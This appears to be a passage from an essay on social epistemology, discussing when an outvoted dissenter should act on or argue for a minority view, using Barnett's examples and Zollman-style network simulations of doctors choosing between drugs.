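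Barnett thinks that whether a person should act on her belief or her inclination depends on what she is doing. In one of his examples, Holly is one of fifty doctors who treat an illness and also do research on it. Forty-five of them think drug X is more effective, while Holly and four others favour drug Y. In past disagreements, the larger group has been right nine times out of ten. Holly should give her patients X, but she may have good reason to study Y.

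Gavin, another of Barnett's characters, is an expert who favours a policy that most other experts think harmful, and he has usually been wrong when in the minority. As governor, he should veto the policy. On an advisory committee, he should argue for it, so that the others can check whether his reasons are flawed. Barnett doesn't settle how Gavin should vote in a referendum. The experts' opinion is a reason to vote against the policy, but a large electorate may be more accurate if citizens vote on their own judgments.

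### Investigating the less likely answer

Holly's research can help the other doctors because a community that abandons an option too early stops collecting the evidence that would show its mistake. Kevin Zollman simulated this problem in his 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, using a model that two economists had proposed.

The model can represent doctors choosing between two drugs. They know the old drug works 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but for all they know the figure is 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random credence that the new drug is better. In every round, she gives the drug she prefers to a batch of patients, shares the results with the colleagues she is connected to, and updates by Bayes' rule. Only patients on the new drug provide information, so if every doctor comes to prefer the old one, the community never corrects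 its mistake.

When ten doctors each treat 1,000 patients a round and all see everyone's results, the group settles on the better drug about 89% of the time. This rises to about 97% when each doctor sees only her own results and those of two neighbours. The margin formula helps to explain why. A patient on the new drug is like a judge with a competence of 50.1%. Among 10,000 such patients, successes outnumber failures by 20 on average, but with a standard deviation of 100, so the pooled results of a round are misleading about 42% of the time. If all ten doctors see the same unlucky results, they may all give up the new drug at once, but if each sees only part of them, some will probably keep testing it. But less connected groups take longer to agree.

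*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) repeats the simulations with success rates for the better option from 50.1% to 70%, batches of 1 to 6,000 trials and groups of 4 to 100, running each combination at least 10,000 times. Limiting communication made groups more reliable only when there were few researchers, small batches and very similar options. On easier problems it only slowed them down. If the new drug worked 51% of the time, the pooled results of 10,000 patients would be misleading in only about 2% of rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that the model describes something that might happen in real communities, and that it gives limited support for advising scientists to communicate less.

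The outvoted member has already heard the others, so she faces a slightly different question, which is whether she has to keep her old credence to be useful. *The Mix Matters*, by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, tests this in a version of the model where everyone shares all results and the options again succeed 50.1% and 50% of the time. Members of some groups average their credences after every round, while members of other groups ignore one another's credences. When members test only the option they think best, the groups that average do worse, because all their members end up testing the same option. But if each member has a 0.5% chance per round of testing the option she thinks worse, both kinds of group do equally well.

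Justin and colleagues' third rule is to stick with the current option until the other has looked better for a set number of rounds. With a wait of 50 rounds, groups of ten that average find the better option 93.1% of the time, compared with 95.7% for groups that don't. In this model, then, most of the benefit of dissent comes from continuing to test the unpopular answer, which a member can do even after conceding that the majority is probably right.

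However, she may have little incentive to. Zollman (2025) describes exploration as a public good in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, because the explorer takes the risk of trying an option that is probably worse while everyone benefits from the results. Individuals may therefore explore too little, for much the same reason that List and Pettit's committee members don't read the applications. But Wu and O'Connor (2022) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever keeps a community's research varied can also delay its agreement on a successful theory.

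### Whether it is sincere to argue for the minority answer

Arguing for an answer one thinks improbable can look dishonest, but Barnett replies that it differs from competitive debate, where speakers are assigned a side. He imagines Pat, a philosopher who finds the arguments for physicalism, the view that everything is physical, more convincing than the objections. When most of her colleagues turn against physicalism, her credence in it may fall below 50%. But the arguments still seem right to her, so she can defend them without pretending.

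This is a good defence of giving reasons, but a weaker defence of simply asserting a conclusion. After a 7 to 5 vote for guilt, the outvoted juror's credence in innocence is 31%. If she tells the others that the defendant is innocent, they will naturally assume that she believes it. But she can honestly say that she still sees nothing wrong with his alibi.

She might also persuade the group of something false. Barnett expects good judges to be persuaded more often when the dissenter is right, but the size of the difference matters. Suppose the minority answer is 25% likely to be right, and the group will adopt it if her argument convinces them. If she says nothing, the group is right 75% of the time. If sound arguments convince them 80% of the time and unsound ones 10% of the time, letting her speak raises that to 87.5%. If unsound arguments convince them 40% of the time, it falls to 65%.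 At a credence of 25%, speaking up helps only if the group is more than three times as likely to accept a sound argument as an unsound one. A persuasive speaker before poor judges of argument should therefore take care to mention what counts against her view.

### Reporting both judgments

Listeners can also count a dissenter's opinion twice. If the outvoted juror repeats after the 7 to 5 vote that she thinks the defendant is innocent, someone who mistakes this for a new vote will put the probability of guilt at 60% instead of 69%.

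The opposite mistake can happen when a dissenter concedes. In an example from *Six Roles for Inclination*, two equally good doctors reach conflicting diagnoses and then compare notes. The modest one suspends judgment, while the stubborn one doesn't change her mind. A patient who hears only their final opinions may think one doctor has no view and the other is confident. If each is right 80% of the time, he might give the stubborn doctor's diagnosis an 80% chance of being right, when it should be 50%. The modest doctor's final opinion already takes account of the stubborn doctor's, so the patient has counted the stubborn doctor's opinion twice.

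The outvoted member can prevent both mistakes by separately reporting the answer she reached by considering the question itself and her credence now that she knows what the others think. The juror could say that the testimony led her to "innocent", and that after seeing the vote she puts the probability of guilt at 69%. The others should combine her first judgment with everyone else's, and they can use her updated credence to check their arithmetic or to see how she would act. She can keep defending the alibi without misleading anyone, because the others know she isn't claiming to believe the defendant innocent.

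The two reports need not come in that order. If a player sees the star's answer before she tries the problem, she should still report the judgment she reaches from the problem alone. That can be hard, because knowing the answer may influence her reasoning. It is safer for members to write down their own judgments before they hear anyone else's.

Even with separate reports, we still need to know how reliable the members are and whether they all relied on the same witness. Separate reports also don't make anyone do the work, since a lazy member can write down a guess. Keeping score of the written judgments would expose her, but slowly. On average, it takes about 150 questions for a judge's record to favour, by 20 to 1, the hypothesis that she is right 60% of the time over the hypothesis that she is guessing.
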